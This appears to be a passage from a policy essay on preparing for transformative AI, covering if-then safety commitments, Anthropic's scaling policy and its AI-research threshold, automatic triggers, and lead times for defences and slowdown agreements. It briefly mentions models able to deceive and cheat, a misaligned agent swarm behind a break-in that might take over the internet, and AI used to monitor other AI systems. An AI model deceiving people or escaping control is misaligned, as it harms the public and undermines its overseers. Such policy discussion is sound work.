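People can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on a timeline. Someone who thinks AI will never be much help to a terrorist can still promise to add safeguards if it is, and will expect never to have to add them.

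The test has to leave enough time to build the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the relevant ability doubles every three months. The ability will quadruple in that time, so the test has to trigger action at a quarter of the dangerous level. A company that tests only for the dangerous level will have to pause each time until the safeguard is ready.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a version of the if-then commitment that requires the safeguard first. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. An ordinary if-then commitment instead lets a company continue until a test finds something dangerous.

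### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the original as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still calls the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

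In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the commitment to pause, according to the summary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some people felt misled. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it.

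One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The February wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can now meet the threshold in two ways:

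- It has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects twice as much progress in a year as it would normally make. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

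Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

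Counting expectations makes sense because test scores rise only after the research that improved them. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become. METR had seen far more of the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help competitors.

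At the threshold, the policy calls for closer supervision. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of its models' aims.

On 30 November Amodei announced further measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. The company was also moving more than 100 people into safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to improve later ones.

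Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). If each new model makes research 50 per cent faster than the previous one did, a 14-day wait would set the company back by less than five days, and a 90-day wait by 30 days.

It is unclear whether the threshold caused any of this. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company announced these measures almost three weeks after saying it had met the threshold, and nobody outside it could have held it to them in advance.

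### Should triggers be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments: AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either should make planners revise any assumption that transformative AI is far away, but would not commit them to a particular response.

Both triggers are hard to apply. If METR's time horizon kept rising at its fastest measured rate, it would have reached two working weeks, or 80 hours, by about October 2026. At the slowest rate, it would get there in summer 2027. METR's tasks are too easy for the best models, so the results can't show which rate is right.

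The other trigger depends on how people count AI's share of the work. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of AI work for each day of human work puts that share at 76 per cent. But people still had to step in during many of the longer tasks, so someone could reasonably argue that AI had substantially automated much less than half of the research.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as tripwires for an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

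The same history can also support binding triggers. Nobody had promised to act on those milestones, so it is not surprising that they had little effect. People who put off the decision may also have to make it under commercial pressure, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in. A promise gives little protection if the company can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than nine months before it met the research threshold.

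Stock exchanges already use automatic triggers. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule took effect twice in the first four trading days, and regulators suspended it that week because it seemed to make investors rush to sell before trading stopped.

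AI companies might similarly rush to finish a training run before a threshold took effect. Automatic triggers are therefore safest when the action is brief and easy to reverse. A government could make the review binding but leave the final response open. For example, if a model passed an agreed test, the law could make the company wait 30 days before using it widely, while a named minister decided what to do and published the reasons. The government wouldn't be stuck with a response designed years earlier, but the minister couldn't simply ignore the result.

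Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what models can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can depend on observed job losses and wages. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the indicators, because repeatedly stopping and restarting it is costly.

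### What to have ready

**Safety research and testing.** Britain's AI Security Institute took about two years from its founding to test its first 30 or so models. Another country could copy its methods, but would have to compete for the few people with experience. Testing capacity is useful no matter when transformative AI arrives.

Safety research has no obvious finishing date, and some of it may be impossible to do early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Those models could not deceive people or cheat in any significant way. Today's models can, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks one or two extra years of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, some of the most valuable research becomes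 possible only when little time is left to do it.

A government can write a basic incident response plan in a few months. It should establish who can order a company to disconnect a model, who warns the likely victims, and how officials will communicate if their usual networks fail. Hugging Face had to go to the police without knowing who had attacked it, so even an agreed list of contacts at AI companies would have been useful.

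Governments also need quick ways to reach each other. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and it was working ten weeks later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

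**Defences against cyberattacks.** A software fix can take minutes to install on one computer, but a large organisation may need months to install it everywhere. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the weakness that WannaCry later exploited, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts that May. Replacing old control equipment in power stations and waterworks can take many years.

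*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than people can protect it against the risks. Anthropic, despite its expertise, recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A small water company probably has fewer systems, but it has far fewer people who can protect them.

**Defences against biological attacks.** Factories, trial networks and stocks of protective equipment have to exist before an attack, and some of them take years to build. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days.

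A government could expand checks on synthetic DNA orders more quickly. Many suppliers already look for dangerous sequences, so it would mainly need to make the checks compulsory and make sure they worked. All these defences would also help against natural epidemics, just as better computer security helps against ordinary criminals, so they are worth having whenever transformative AI arrives.

**Unemployment insurance and retraining.** In March 2020 the US Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who lost jobs because of Covid. Many states' computer systems were too old to calculate the right amount for each person, so Congress gave everyone on unemployment benefits an extra $600 a week. The payments began within weeks, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work. A government can therefore help people quickly if it accepts a crude scheme, but a more accurate one requires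 years of work beforehand.

The United States also has an automatic trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Under a 1970 law, states extend them when unemployment is high and well above its level in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as rising, and Congress had to let states compare it with an earlier year. Governments should test a trigger for AI job losses against slow, lasting declines in employment as well as sudden ones.

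Better unemployment insurance would be useful in any recession. The value of retraining depends more on how AI develops, since a two-year course is wasted if AI takes over the new job before the student finishes. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI rapidly automates a broad range of office work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time for retraining to help.

### Agreements to slow down

Slowing AI development would give people more time for all the other preparations, but it is also a restriction, so it needs a stronger justification than the others do.

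In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier", that is, to keep improving AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

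Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

A willing company can take the first step in weeks. Anthropic committed to it in September, and METR published its assessment of the company's progress in early November.

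The second step is slower because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and help pace the whole industry. But he had acknowledged in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress can take several years to act.

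International agreements may take longer still. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. In July 1963 they agreed on one in less than two weeks, but it did not cover underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The earlier talks were useful because the negotiators already knew which kind of ban each side could accept. Governments could start working out how to verify limits on AI before they are ready to agree on any.

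The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would benefit the leader.

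In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that even the standards Anthropic wants others to match are badly inadequate. But Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Both think the law should set a minimum that American states can exceed in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause.

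Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary limits, because the companies choose them. A law could apply to everyone, but legislators would still need advice from people who do not work for the companies.

### What can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total capacity for mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect total research effort to grow far faster once AI does a large share of the world's research.

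People and institutions would not speed up nearly as much. At ten times the normal speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

One might hope to leave the resulting problems to more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of them, such as finding new drugs, but give several reasons why others cannot wait:

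- Some problems may arrive before AI that is both capable and trustworthy enough to solve them. A small group might use earlier systems to build new weapons or seize power.
- Some opportunities disappear. The first laws on property in space, or on the rights of digital beings if any deserve them, could set precedents that are hard to change. Countries may also share power more willingly before they know who will win.
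- Some reforms take a long time however good the advice is. A key American meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice.
- People's choices now affect when AI can help, how good its help is, and who gets it. A government that bans its staff from using AI may be unable to use it in an emergency.

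They therefore want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group controls them all. They also want people to build AI tools for better decisions, remove needless obstacles to using AI in government, and begin designing institutions for new problems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will be transformative, but expect slower effects because people and organisations take time to change. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that people should see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity.

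They do not conclude that preparation can wait. They want societal resilience to become central to defending against AI's risks, and call it the most neglected defence. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by keeping hospitals open during a cyberattack. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think society can rely only on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

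The two groups recommend some of the same things. Both want to reform slow institutions before AI overwhelms them. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe. Faster testing would also remove one of the delays that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse. Both groups also think aligning AI is only part of the job, and both want a better understanding of how far AI can speed up AI research.

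They disagree mainly about how long such delays will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. But an AI company can adopt a new research tool much faster than a hospital can. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research.

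If Kapoor and colleagues are right, laws about space or digital beings can probably wait. Faster clinical trials, stronger hospitals and officials who can use AI would be valuable on either view, so governments can begin that work without settling the disagreement.

### If the shortest forecasts are right

Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, thirteen months from now. The table gives rough estimates of what a government could have ready by then if it started now.

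| Preparation | Approximate lead time | Useful whatever the date? | Possible by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident plans and hotlines | Weeks to months | Yes | Basic versions of both |
| Testing capacity | One to two years for a new body | Yes | A small team, or a larger version of an existing one |
| Safety research | No fixed end | Mostly, though work on current models may become outdated | Some results, but no assurance that they are enough |
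| Cyber defences | Days to months for fixes, years for old equipment | Yes | Urgent fixes and better backups |
| Biological defences | Months for DNA checks and stockpiles, years for factories | Yes | Wider DNA checks and larger stockpiles |
| Unemployment insurance | Weeks for flat payments, years for full reform | Yes | Flat payments |
| Retraining | Years | No, because it depends on which jobs remain | Small trials |
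| Slowing development | Weeks for one company's promise, years for most laws and treaties | No, because it is most useful when AI is near | Voluntary limits, and possibly an emergency law |

If the short forecasts are right, there would not be time to finish preparations such as a reformed benefits system, large retraining programmes, modern equipment throughout the power grid and a verifiable treaty. A government that took those forecasts seriously would need temporary substitutes. It could draft a law for flat payments, decide which parts of the grid operators should be able to run by hand, and ask companies to agree on waiting periods before using new models to build their successors.

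It should still start the longer projects. Even Lifland and colleagues think there is a substantial chance that this level of AI will arrive after 2027, and a slowdown of a year or two could give people time to finish some of the work.
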